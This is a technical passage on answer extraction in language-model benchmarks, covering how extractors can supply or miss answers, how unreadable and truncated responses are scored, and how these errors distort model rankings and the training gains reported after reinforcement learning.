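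|---|---|---|---|---|
| xFinder-Llama | A | 58.9 | 68.2 | 40.2 |
| xFinder-Llama | B | 54.0 | 69.6 | 37.6 |
| xFinder-Llama | C | 15.3 | 74.8 | 11.4 |
| xFinder-Qwen | A | 45.7 | 29.3 | 13.4 |
| xFinder-Qwen | B | 43.2 | 28.0 | 12.1 |
| xFinder-Qwen | C | 96.9 | 23.1 | 22.4 |

With four options, guessing would be right about 25% of the time. xFinder-Llama was right far more often, so it was clearly using knowledge of the subject. It did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly newer version of the model behind xFinder-Llama, which scored between 66.8% and 71.6% when it took the same benchmark. The two were also close on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, where 82.3% to 89.9% of the options xFinder-Llama named were correct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 80.6% and 87.7%.

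xFinder-Qwen, which is much smaller, was mostly guessing. Template C looks like an ordinary answer phrase followed by an option, and the extractor probably just took one of the options after the phrase. This still produced false credit for 22.4% of the responses, about twice as much as xFinder-Llama gave on that template. An extractor can therefore give unearned credit without being able to solve anything.

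The effect on a real benchmark depends on how often responses lack an answer:

false credit from missing answers = u × r × a

Here u is the share of responses without an answer, r is the share of those for which the extractor names an option, and a is the share of those options that match the key. When the prompt asked for reasoning, 18 of the 250 human-labelled responses ran out of tokens, refused or did not engage with the question or its options, so u was 7.2%. If xFinder-Llama had treated all 18 as it treated template A, it would have added 2.9 points to the average score. When the prompt asked for a fixed format, only 2 of 250 responses had no answer, and the same calculation gives 0.3 points.

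These figures are rough. Templates A and B are worded almost like requests to find the correct option, which is rare in real responses. But a response that stops in the middle of a calculation may contain most of the working, which makes the question easier for the extractor to solve.

### Evidence from current models

The two models behind xFinder date from 2024. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes where models write their answers, provides some indirect evidence about newer extractors. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read 2,720 responses from models with seven billion parameters, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements. All three saw the question and options. Their instructions were not to solve the question and to return NONE if the response committed to no option or to several.

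Lyu compared the Claude models' readings with a cautious text rule that accepts only explicitly stated answers. When the rule found a letter, the Claude models returned the same one 98.6% of the time. The roughly one in ten responses where only the Claude models found an answer are more informative. If they had been solving the questions, their answers there should have been mostly correct, since the questions came from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are fairly easy for models this strong. But their letter matched the key only 39.1% of the time on responses from models before reinforcement learning and 52.2% on responses from models after it.

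This suggests that the extractors were mostly reading answers rather than supplying them, but it is not conclusive because nobody checked the responses by hand. Sonnet and Haiku agreed on 98.2% of responses. That is weak evidence, since two strong models would also agree if they had both solved the question themselves.

The study also shows that a text rule can supply answers. In a pilot, a loose rule accepted any word after "answer is" or an equals sign. It returned an answer when the response stated none in 10.0% of the original model's outputs and 4.2% of the trained model's. A rule can't solve the question, though, so any such answer is correct only by chance.

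### Restating another model's reasoning

Jo and colleagues have the tested model restate its answer after its reasoning, and they also tried having a different model restate it. If restating only meant reading off the answer, any competent model should give about the same score. The table shows MMLU scores in percent. Its second column gives the restating model's own score when it answers without reasoning, where they measured it.

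| Restating model | Own score without reasoning | Restating R1-Llama-8B's reasoning | Restating Qwen3-32B's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.0 | 68.8 | 87.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 66.2 | 70.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 72.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7 | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 72.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | 68.9 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 67.8 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | – | 67.5 | 86.9 |

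The last column is reassuring because Llama-3.2-1B could not have supplied many of the answers itself. It reached 86.5% when it restated Qwen3-32B's reasoning, but scored at most 48.1% when Molfese and colleagues tested it on MMLU-Redux.

The results for R1-Llama-8B's reasoning are harder to interpret. The score was 68.8% when the model restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them. Qwen3-8B may have supplied some correct answers, but the 3.7-point gap could have other causes.

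One explanation is that R1-Llama-8B failed to complete its reasoning in 6.7% of responses, so whichever model restated the answer had to finish it. If each model answered those questions as accurately as it does without reasoning, Qwen3-8B would gain 6.7% of the 19.2-point difference between the models' own scores, or about 1.3 points. The restating model would still be supplying the answer in these cases, but they explain only about a third of the gap.

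Qwen3-8B could also be better at reading. R1-Llama-8B might struggle to turn its conclusion into a letter when it has to answer immediately. However, it restated Qwen3-32B's reasoning almost as accurately as Qwen3-32B itself did. If reading is the problem, R1-Llama-8B's own responses must be unusually hard to read.

The remaining possibility is that Qwen3-8B corrected mistakes. When R1-Llama-8B has reached a wrong answer, it will probably repeat that answer, while a different model may give more weight to the correct option. The three larger Qwen3 models all raised the score by 2.4 to 3.7 points, while the three smallest models changed it by no more than 1.3 points in either direction. This is consistent with the stronger models adding their own knowledge. But Qwen3-32B has more knowledge than Qwen3-8B and raised the score slightly less, so knowledge is probably not the whole explanation.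 Human labels for the restated answers would show whether mistakes were corrected, but the study reports only scores for this test.

### Whether extractors favor their own family

The restating test shows no sign that an extractor able to add knowledge also favors responses from related models. Replacing R1-Llama-8B with Qwen3-8B as the restating model raised the score for R1-Llama-8B's reasoning by 3.7 points, but raised the score for Qwen3-32B's reasoning, which comes from the same family as the new restating model, by only 0.4. This would make sense if related models share mistakes, because an extractor would then correct fewer of its own family's errors.

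*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) checked this more directly. It used Qwen3 30B to extract values such as ticket prices and departure times, and people judged whether the extracted values were right. The extractor was right for 96.5% of responses from Qwen3 4B, 98.1% from Qwen3 30B itself, 98.5% from Mistral Small and 98.6% from Command A. It was no more accurate on responses from Qwen models than on the others. But these figures don't show whether the errors raised or lowered scores, so an extractor could be equally accurate for every model and still favor some of them.

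### Hiding the question

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, changed models' internal activations to make them behave like a mathematics teacher or a quiz contestant. When the prompt contained no worked examples, they used GPT-4o to extract the models' answers. They report that GPT-4o can occasionally answer a question itself when a response is unclear, so they gave it only the response, without the question, and told it to stick to the model's answer.

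This matters little for arithmetic, where the extractor only has to copy a number, but it is a bigger problem for multiple choice. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-4o had to return a letter from a to e using an extraction prompt that did not include what the letters stood for. If a response named its option only in words, such as "television", GPT-4o could not match it to a letter unless the response had also repeated the options.

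The scores suggest that this may have happened often. Gemma2-2B scored 17.2% on CommonsenseQA without examples, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. With one worked example, it scored 56.4%. The example showed the model where to write its letter, which a text rule then extracted. Examples can also improve the answers themselves, and a limit of 150 tokens may have cut some responses short, so it isn't clear how much hiding the options lowered the first score. Still, some of the reported improvement from steering could have come from responses stating a letter more often.

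Liu and colleagues compromise by showing the extractor the options but not the question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which tells the extractor not to invent content and to return "ABSTAIN" if the model declined to answer. Seeing the options lets the extractor match "television" to its letter, but it may still supply an answer itself. Molfese and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did well on multiple-choice benchmarks when shown only the options.

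Hiding the question also does little to prevent the extractor from supplying the answer when the response repeats the important details. If a response to the pencil problem stopped at "168 pencils, minus the 30 broken ones, leaves", any capable extractor could return 138 without seeing the question.

Splitting extraction into two steps would be safer for multiple choice. First, a model call would see only the response and copy out the words that state the answer. A second step would match those words to an option without seeing the reasoning, so it would have no unfinished calculation to complete. It could still guess if the copied words were vague.

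### Requiring a quotation

Lyu had the Claude models quote the shortest phrase that showed the answer. *QVAC Genesis III* instead asks its extractor to explain which indicators in the response led to the extracted answer. A program can check a quotation against the response, but an explanation can sound convincing even if the response contains no answer.

This check works well on blank responses and refusals, because there is nothing suitable to quote. It would not have caught the errors in the test with listed options. Those responses contained the text of every option, so xFinder could have quoted the correct one and passed. A program can confirm that a phrase is present, but not that the model gave it as its final answer. A person can often judge this from the quotation, which takes much less time to read than the whole response.

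An exact comparison of quotations also denies credit for some correct readings, because the extractor may tidy up a formula or change the punctuation. Ignoring spaces and formatting marks would avoid most of these failures.

### Using a weaker extractor

A small model can't supply many correct answers to hard questions. In the restating test, the three models with about one billion parameters or fewer always came within 1.5 points of the score that the tested model got by restating its own answer. A small model is therefore an attractive extractor when the response states its answer clearly.

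But xFinder-Qwen's results show the limits of this approach. It gave much less false credit than xFinder-Llama on templates A and B, but about twice as much on template C. A weak extractor guesses an answer instead of solving the question, and how often it guesses depends on what the response looks like. A stronger model that reliably returns "no valid answer" would be better than either version of xFinder.

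### Testing with blank responses

Evaluators can measure how often an extractor supplies its own answer by giving it real questions with responses that contain no answer. Any option it names is then an error, and if those options match the answer key at a rate above chance, the extractor is solving the questions rather than guessing. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* did something similar for restated answers by removing the original reasoning.

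An empty response is the easiest test to prepare but also the easiest for the extractor to pass. Real responses cut off just before the answer are more realistic and still simple to make. A few refusals and lists of options would cover other common cases.

The test can be small. If an extractor correctly returns "no valid answer" for all 300 responses in a random sample, its true error rate on responses of that kind is probably below 1%, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the sample size. If 7.2% of a model's real responses had no answer and resembled the sample, an error rate below 1% would add less than 0.1 points to the score.

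To test whether an extractor corrects wrong answers, the evaluator needs responses that clearly give a wrong option as the final answer, and should count how often the extractor returns the correct option instead. Blank responses can't be used for this test.

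## Whether a response with no readable answer should count as wrong

Even a reliable extractor returns nothing for some responses, either because the model gave no answer or because the extractor missed the one it gave. The evaluator can count such a response as wrong, drop it from the total, or run a more tolerant extractor on it.

Suppose a model responds to 100 questions. The extractor finds an answer in 80 of the responses, and 60 of those answers are correct. A more tolerant extractor finds answers in 15 of the other 20, and 6 of those answers are correct.

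| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count unreadable responses as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Drop unreadable responses | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Read them again, then count the rest as wrong | 66 / 100 | 66% |

The first score is the share of questions the model answered correctly in a form the first extractor could read. The second is the model's accuracy on the responses that extractor could read. The third comes closer to the share of questions the model answered correctly in any form.

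Let e be the extraction rate, a the accuracy among readable responses, and b the share of unreadable responses whose intended answer is correct. If the extractor makes no mistakes on the responses it can read, the accuracy of the intended answers is

Acc(f, h) = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Counting unreadable responses as wrong assumes that none of them are correct, and dropping them assumes that they are correct as often as the readable ones. If 60% of all responses are readable and correct and another 20% are unreadable, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. A second reading of the unreadable responses is an attempt to measure how many of them are correct.

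The values of a and b are unlikely to be equal. Hard questions tend to need longer working, which is more likely to reach the token limit, and a model may decline questions it can't answer. Dropping responses with no readable answer also rewards a model for not answering. If a model answered only the 50 questions it was surest of out of 100 and got 45 right, it would score 90% if the evaluator dropped the rest and 45% if the evaluator counted them as wrong.

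### How far dropping can raise a score

The security audit by Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in CTI-Bench, in a task that asks models to identify the root causes of security flaws. The task's official scoring leaves out unreadable responses. The program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct, so the model scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. With an extraction rate that low, the formula allows any true accuracy from 0.2% to nearly 100%, so neither score is very informative about the model. When the researchers reran the model with standardised settings and used a language model to extract and judge the answers, it scored 70.9%.

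A different benchmark, SecEval, gave Gemma-4 9.5%. Someone comparing the two official percentages would conclude that the model was superb at finding root causes and hopeless at general security questions. Under the standardised settings its SecEval score was 78.3%, slightly higher than its score for root causes. (The original SecEval prompt had also led the model to pick one option on many questions that required several.)

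In one AthenaBench task, a model rates the severity of a security flaw by writing a code in a standard notation. The official scoring program measures how far the predicted severity is from the true one, and drops codes it can't read. Berriche and colleagues rescored the same responses, giving each unreadable code the largest possible error. This lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points and by as much as 85.4.

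Giving an unreadable code the largest possible error is harsh, since a model that always guessed a middling severity would do better than one that made a small mistake in the notation. But if an unreadable code scores zero, a model's score can't fall by more than the share of its codes that were unreadable. The median affected model must therefore have given unreadable codes for more than half of the questions, which was not apparent from its official score.

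### The argument for counting them as wrong

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a combination of 54 existing benchmarks, and uses it to test 15 open models in English and Korean. For questions with short or multiple-choice answers, the prompt asks, in English or Korean, for a final answer in `\boxed{}`. The researchers count extraction failures as wrong because these failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. In their main example, Gemma-3-4B, extraction failed on 97.99% of Korean responses but only 13.33% of English ones. Since the instruction was the same in both languages, they argue that the gap must come at least partly from the model's Korean.

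They then improved the rules for Korean, which look for phrases such as the Korean for "the correct answer is B", and scored all the responses again. Gemma-3-4B's failure rate fell to 1.14%. For OLMo-3-7B it fell from 66.77% to 14.81%, and no model remained above 15%. So nearly all the Gemma responses that the first rule had rejected apparently did contain an answer, and the original failure rate mostly measured whether the model could write a box when instructed in Korean. (A separate breakdown in the paper still lists 43.4% of this model's Korean responses as unreadable. The paper does not explain the difference, so the 1.14% needs some caution.)

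The researchers then found a better argument for their policy. They read 160 responses that the improved rules still could not parse, and only 2 contained a valid answer. The others gave irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or never answered. Such a response is useless to a user, so counting it as wrong seems reasonable. But the sample had only ten responses per model, so it could easily have missed a problem specific to one model.

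The new rules barely changed how the models ranked in each category. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.99 overall and at least 0.98 for every type of category. In a single ranking of 15 models, 0.99 is about what you get if one model climbs two places and two others each drop one. That fits the researchers' explanation that the remaining differences came mainly from Gemma-3-4B. A high correlation shows that the other models kept their order, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to use a model that the old rule misread.

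How many points a model loses under this policy depends on what the extractor accepts. RedSage-Bench reports three scores for the same responses and doesn't say which is the main one. Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in security, scored 0.3% under exact match, which normally requires the response to consist of the answer alone. It scored 80.0% under prefix match, which normally requires only that the response begin with the answer. The model evidently tended to start with the right letter and then keep writing. The 0.3% may measure format-following, but Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks they audited sets out to test that.

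### Failures fall unevenly across models

If extraction failed equally often for every model, counting failures as wrong would at least treat them all alike. The measurements by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show that it does not. The table gives the points that seven of their models lost because the text rule found no answer:

| Model | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
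|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 2.6 | 18.1 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.1 | 0.1 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Larger models usually follow the format better, but on mathematics Llama-3 70B followed it far less often than the 8B version. More than 60% of its mathematics responses had no readable answer. Given how many points the model lost as a result, somewhat under half of those responses must have been correct. An evaluator who had tested the rule on Llama-3 8B would not have seen this problem.

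The failure rate can also change when the same model gets a different prompt. *CAVEWOMAN* tested whether models can save tokens by answering in a clipped style, without articles or prepositions. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, this seemed to raise Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy by about 35 points, but it also made the answers much easier to extract. The last row of the table shows accuracy divided by extraction rate.

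| Gemma-4-E4B | Full sentences | Clipped style |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with unreadable responses counted as wrong | 36.5% | 71.9% |
| Extraction rate | 49.2% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy among readable responses | 74.2% | 81.8% |

Among readable responses, the gain is only 7.6 points. This is also an imperfect estimate of the true effect, because the clipped style made many more responses readable and the two groups cover different questions. But it suggests that most of the apparent improvement came from extraction. Training a model to write its answer in the expected place can produce a similarly misleading gain.

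The study therefore reports a gain from clipped answers only if the extraction rate for full sentences was at least 95%. More than half of its combinations of model, benchmark and type of compression (45 of 80) fell below that threshold. This precaution is sensible but applies only to gains. If the clipped style made a model's answers harder to extract, any loss of accuracy would look larger than it was.

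The most extreme case was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA. With a prompt that did not specify a format, the extractor found an answer in only 3.7% of responses, and the model scored 1.0%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a last line beginning "Answer:", the model scored 88.2%. With the first prompt, deleting the articles and prepositions from the questions appeared to raise the model's accuracy from 1.0% to 6.0%.

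### Responses that stop before the answer

Truncation probably explains some of the low extraction rates in *CAVEWOMAN*. The prompt for full sentences asked for step-by-step reasoning with the answer on the last line, but the program stopped each response after 400 tokens. Verma measured the effect of such a limit directly by running Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and changing only the maximum number of tokens.

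| Token limit | Responses that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Limiting responses to 256 tokens lowered the model's accuracy on elementary-school word problems by more than 40 points. At that limit, only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% were correct. At least one response in ten was therefore scored correct despite hitting the limit, presumably because the model had already stated its answer and was still writing. An evaluator who dropped every response that hit the limit would discard these correct answers.

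None of the three policies deals well with truncation. Counting a truncated response as wrong measures whether the model can finish within the length limit, which is reasonable only if the limit is meant to be part of the test. Dropping truncated responses leaves mainly the questions with short solutions. A more tolerant extractor can't find an answer that the model never wrote, though it might supply one of its own. The evaluator has to raise the limit and run the model again. Verma recommends doing this on a separate set of questions until almost no responses hit the limit and the score levels off.

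Models that reason at length before answering need a much higher token limit. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, every response used all of them on reasoning and never reached an answer. The model still scored 8.4%, so the extractor must have taken some numbers from the unfinished reasoning. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Kimi-K2.6 returned no visible text on 99% to 100% of the questions that called for a compressed answer. *CAVEWOMAN* left the whole model out of its averages instead of dropping single responses. That was probably fairer than reporting a score near zero, because the failures came from how the test allocated tokens.

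Responses can also end early because of a stop sequence, a string that makes the program stop generating text. RedSage-Bench uses a line break as its stop sequence. Qwen3.6 produced a line break during its opening reasoning, so the program saved an empty response. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish and removed the reasoning before extraction, its score rose by 85.9 points.

### Publishing a strict and a tolerant score

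If the responses are complete, an evaluator can report two scores instead of choosing a single policy. The strict score counts every response that breaks the required format as wrong. For the tolerant score, the evaluator rereads those responses and counts only the remaining failures as wrong. The tolerant score is probably the better measure of knowledge or reasoning, and the difference between the two shows how much the format requirement lowered each model's score.

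MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes this approach for a benchmark in which models take measurements from medical images. Its published scores come from a strict text rule that accepts an answer only between two tags. A second model, Gemma-4-31B, then reads every response, and the program produces a second report beside the first. The second reading raised the extraction rate on all three types of task, across 18 models:

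| Task | Responses | Strict rule | After the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours and lesions | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% |

MedVision's "success" rates measure how often the program found an answer, not how often that answer was right. With the second reading, the rate for Llama-3.2-11B on tumours and lesions rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. Without it, readers could easily have concluded that the model could not attempt the task.

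The extractor receives neither the image nor the answer key, so it cannot take the measurement itself. It must quote the sentence that contains the answer, and an ordinary program then copies the digits from the original response. The second report also separates answers in the wrong format from responses that gave no answer. Only about 0.4% of responses remain undetermined because the extractor failed.

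In MedVision, the second reading can add answers but never change one that the strict rule found. This protects the published figures, but it also preserves the strict rule's mistakes. If a model put a preliminary value between the tags and corrected it afterwards, both reports would contain the preliminary value. MedVision records how often the two readings agree, which would help reveal such cases.

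Frontier models also lose points because of formatting. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unpublished problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Most problems require a list of answers, which a scoring program compares with the key by position, so one missing line can make every later answer wrong. The researchers scored each model's answers before and after a program repaired superficial faults, such as item labels in front of the answers. Scores range from 0 to 100 and combine exact matches with partial credit for similar spelling.

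| Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from the repair, and Gemini 3.6 Flash overtook it. This mattered because the researchers sent only the two frontier models with the highest repaired scores to the olympiad's human jury. The test had just 14 tasks, so repairing the answers to one or two could move a score by several points. The repair could not help with empty answers.

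The jury gave 79.5 points out of 100 to Claude Opus 4.8 and 60.5 to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Both results were closer to the model's repaired score than to its original score. This is some evidence that the tolerant scores were more accurate, although the jury also gave marks for the models' explanations, which the program ignored.

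## When extraction changes a comparison between models

People mostly use benchmark scores to compare models, or to compare one model before and after training. Extraction errors distort these comparisons most when they affect one side more than the other.

### How errors change a gap

Let a be a model's true accuracy, meaning the share of its responses whose intended answer is correct. The missed-credit rate m is the share of those correct responses that the scorer marks wrong. The false-credit rate f is the share of all other responses that the scorer marks correct. The model's score then has two parts, the credit it deserves and receives, and the credit it receives by mistake:

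measured score = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f = f + a(1 − m − f)

If two models have the same m and f, the separate f drops out when we subtract one score from the other:

measured gap = (a₁ − a₂)(1 − m − f)

With m at 10% and f at 5%, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The better model still comes first, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

Extraction errors distort a comparison more when their rates differ between models. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 70% and the scorer never gives false credit. If it misses 2% of one model's correct responses and 12% of the other's, the models score 68.6% and 61.6%. The seven-point gap comes entirely from extraction, and testing the models on more questions would not remove it.

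Smaller differences can reverse a close ranking. If the scorer never gives credit for a wrong answer, the better model falls behind when a₁(1 − m₁) is less than a₂(1 − m₂). For example, if the true accuracies are 72% and 70% and the scorer misses 2% of the weaker model's correct responses, missing more than 4.7% of the stronger model's is enough to reverse their order.

The same arithmetic applies to a single model before and after training. If training leaves the true accuracy at 70% but lowers the missed-credit rate from 12% to 2%, the score rises by seven points and the model appears to have improved.

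### Uneven errors in practice

The experiments by Molfese and colleagues show how uneven the errors can be. They scored the same responses with text rules and with xFinder, the trained extractor. These are the results on MMLU-Redux, in percent, for a prompt that asks the model to reason before answering:

| Model | Text rules | xFinder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 | 75.8 | +0.6 |
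| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6 | 71.6 | +1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 70.1 | 70.9 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.8 | 44.9 | +6.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.7 | 43.7 | +6.0 |

The order of the models stays the same, but Qwen2.5-7B's lead over Llama-2-7B falls from 37.5 points to 32.1. Some of the six points that the two weakest models gained may be false credit, since xFinder sometimes returns an option when a response contains no answer.

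The choice of extractor also affects whether reasoning seems to help these two models. When the prompt asked only for an answer in a fixed format, Llama-2-7B scored 43.1% under the text rules and 43.3% under xFinder. Asking it to reason first lowered its score by 5.4 points under the text rules but made almost no difference under xFinder. Llama-3.2-1B shows the same pattern, with a loss of 5.4 points under the text rules and a gain of 0.6 under xFinder.

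On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions, the models' ranking changed. The first two score columns use a prompt with no format instructions. The last column uses the fixed-format prompt, which makes extraction easy.

| Model | Text rules | xFinder | Text rules, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.4 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 80.0 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0 | 85.2 | 87.2 |

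Without format instructions, the text rules rank Llama first and Qwen last of the three models, and xFinder reverses that order. xFinder's order is probably right, because the text rules produce the same order once the prompt specifies the answer format. An evaluator who used only the text rules and the plain prompt would have picked the weakest model.

### Three sizes of one model

Jo and colleagues found similar reversals among reasoning models from a single family. They scored Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU, extracting answers with several text rules and with their own method, which has the model restate its answer.

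| Extraction method | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few exact phrases such as "The answer is" | 8B | 32B | 14B |
| Option letter in brackets | 8B | 14B | 32B |
| Broad "answer is" rule | 14B | 32B | 8B |
| Restated answer | 32B | 14B | 8B |

A rule that takes the last standalone option letter also ranked the 14B model first, so each of the three models came first under at least one method.

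A small difference in how often extraction misses correct answers can reverse the ranking of two models. The 32B model led the 14B model by 2.1 points when both restated their answers but trailed it by 1.7 under the broad rule. If the restated scores are close to the truth and false credit is negligible, the error formula implies that the broad rule caused this reversal by missing about 1.4% of the 14B model's correct responses and 5.7% of the 32B model's.

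Restating ranks the models by size, as people would expect, and Jo and colleagues count this in its favor. This argument is weak by itself, because an evaluator who picks the extractor that confirms expectations can never discover a smaller model that is better than a larger one. But two other results support the same ranking. Letter probabilities without reasoning also put the three models in order of size, and when Jo and colleagues labelled disputed responses by hand, restating matched the labels far more often than the rules did.

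Reversals also occurred on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, the 32B model ranked first under four of the six text rules, though by only 0.1 points under one of them. The 8B model narrowly led under the strictest rule, and the 14B model beat the 32B model by 6.9 points under the rule for an instructed format. On GSM8K, the 8B model beat the 32B model by 2.3 points under the broad rule but trailed it by 3.9 points when both restated their answers.

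### Format gain after reinforcement learning

Comparisons of a model before and after training are especially prone to this problem, because training can change where the model writes its answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and receives a reward when the program finds a correct answer. The model therefore learns to write its answer where the program searches for it, often inside `\boxed{}`. If evaluators later test the model on other subjects with an extractor that also reads from the box, the missed-credit rate may fall sharply while true accuracy barely changes. The part of the measured improvement that comes from this fall is called the format gain.

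Lyu measured this effect on models that other teams had trained and released. One question from ARC-Challenge asks for a runner's average speed. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained by reinforcement learning ends with "Anna's average speed is `\boxed{B}`." Both answers are correct, but an extractor that uses only the contents of `\boxed{}` marks only the second as correct.

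The method uses frozen responses, so nothing changes between one score and the next except the extractor:

1. The base model and its trained successor answer the same questions, and a program stores their responses.
2. An extractor copied from public evaluation or training code scores both sets of responses. The difference between the two scores is the reported gain.
3. A fixed extractor, which Lyu wrote to accept an answer either in a box or in the text, scores the same responses again.
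4. Subtracting the gain under the fixed extractor from the reported gain leaves the format gain.

With h for the public extractor and w for the fixed one,

reported gain = Acc(trained, h) − Acc(base, h)

fixed gain = Acc(trained, w) − Acc(base, w)

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

The format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain. To combine comparisons, Lyu adds up the format gains and the reported gains separately before dividing, so a comparison with a tiny gain can't dominate the result.

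The fixed extractor searches for an option letter in a box, then after "answer is", then after "Answer:", then alone on a line, and finally after "option" or "choice". It stops at the first of these it finds and takes the last letter there. If it finds none, the response counts as wrong.

#### The main result

Lyu tested seven pairs of models, and four showed a clear gain measurable with the fixed extractor. All four trained models come from the SimpleRL releases and have about seven billion parameters. They answered up to 500 questions each from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, with one prompt that asked for a boxed letter and one that did not. A comparison here is one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one public extractor.

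Across 46 comparisons, the mean reported gain was 22.5 points and the mean fixed gain was 4.0. The format share was therefore 82% (95% interval, 77% to 87%). It was 86% under the plain prompt and still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

This happened because the base models boxed their answers less often. Among responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' responses contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. Most of the base models' other answers followed a phrase such as "the answer is". On free-form mathematics questions, where both kinds of model boxed nearly every answer, the format gain under the two box-only extractors was close to zero.

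The 46 comparisons rest on only 20 sets of responses, because several extractors scored the same responses. The three pairs based on Qwen models supply 98.5% of the total reported gain. Lyu included only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, which tends to select cases where the extractor exaggerated the gain. Including every readable comparison with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%.

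Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the study used Claude models as independent readers to check it. They put the format share at 77%, with an interval from 70% to 85%, compared with 82% for the fixed extractor. The Claude estimate attributes slightly more to training because the extra answers those models found favored the trained models. The sample was too small to establish whether the two estimates differ.

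#### One set of responses, three verdicts on training

The choice of extractor can determine whether training appears to have helped. The table shows the gain from training Qwen2.5-7B, measured on the same 500 pairs of responses to ARC-Challenge questions. The prompt asked for a boxed letter.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero code | the last box | +30.6 |
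| Lyu's fixed extractor | a box or a stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math code | a box, then the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals code | a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The loss of 1.8 points is weak evidence about the models, since neither prompt asked for an "Answer:" line and the trained model had learned to use boxes. The gain of 1.0 is harder to dismiss. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses but in only 7 of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct answer in 43 of those 56. Most of these had the chosen option written out on its own line, and some had a box command without its backslash.

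The independent readers judged 80 of these questions and found each model correct on 90% of them. On the same 80, the fixed extractor measured a gain of 7.5 points. So training probably did little or nothing to improve this model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, and even the fixed extractor overstated the gain.

Across all pairs, benchmarks and prompts, the largest and smallest gains that different extractors produced from the same responses differed by a median of 15 points, or about 10 without the simple-evals extractors. Format gain was smaller with extractors that look beyond the box. The share of format gain was 85% and 83% for the two box-only extractors, but 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor.

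### How far the 82% applies

The main result did not hold for the one larger pair of models with enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with a different recipe, DAPO. The format share for this pair was 2.1% across nine comparisons, with an interval from about −19% to 20%. Lyu had said in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models with seven billion parameters or fewer.

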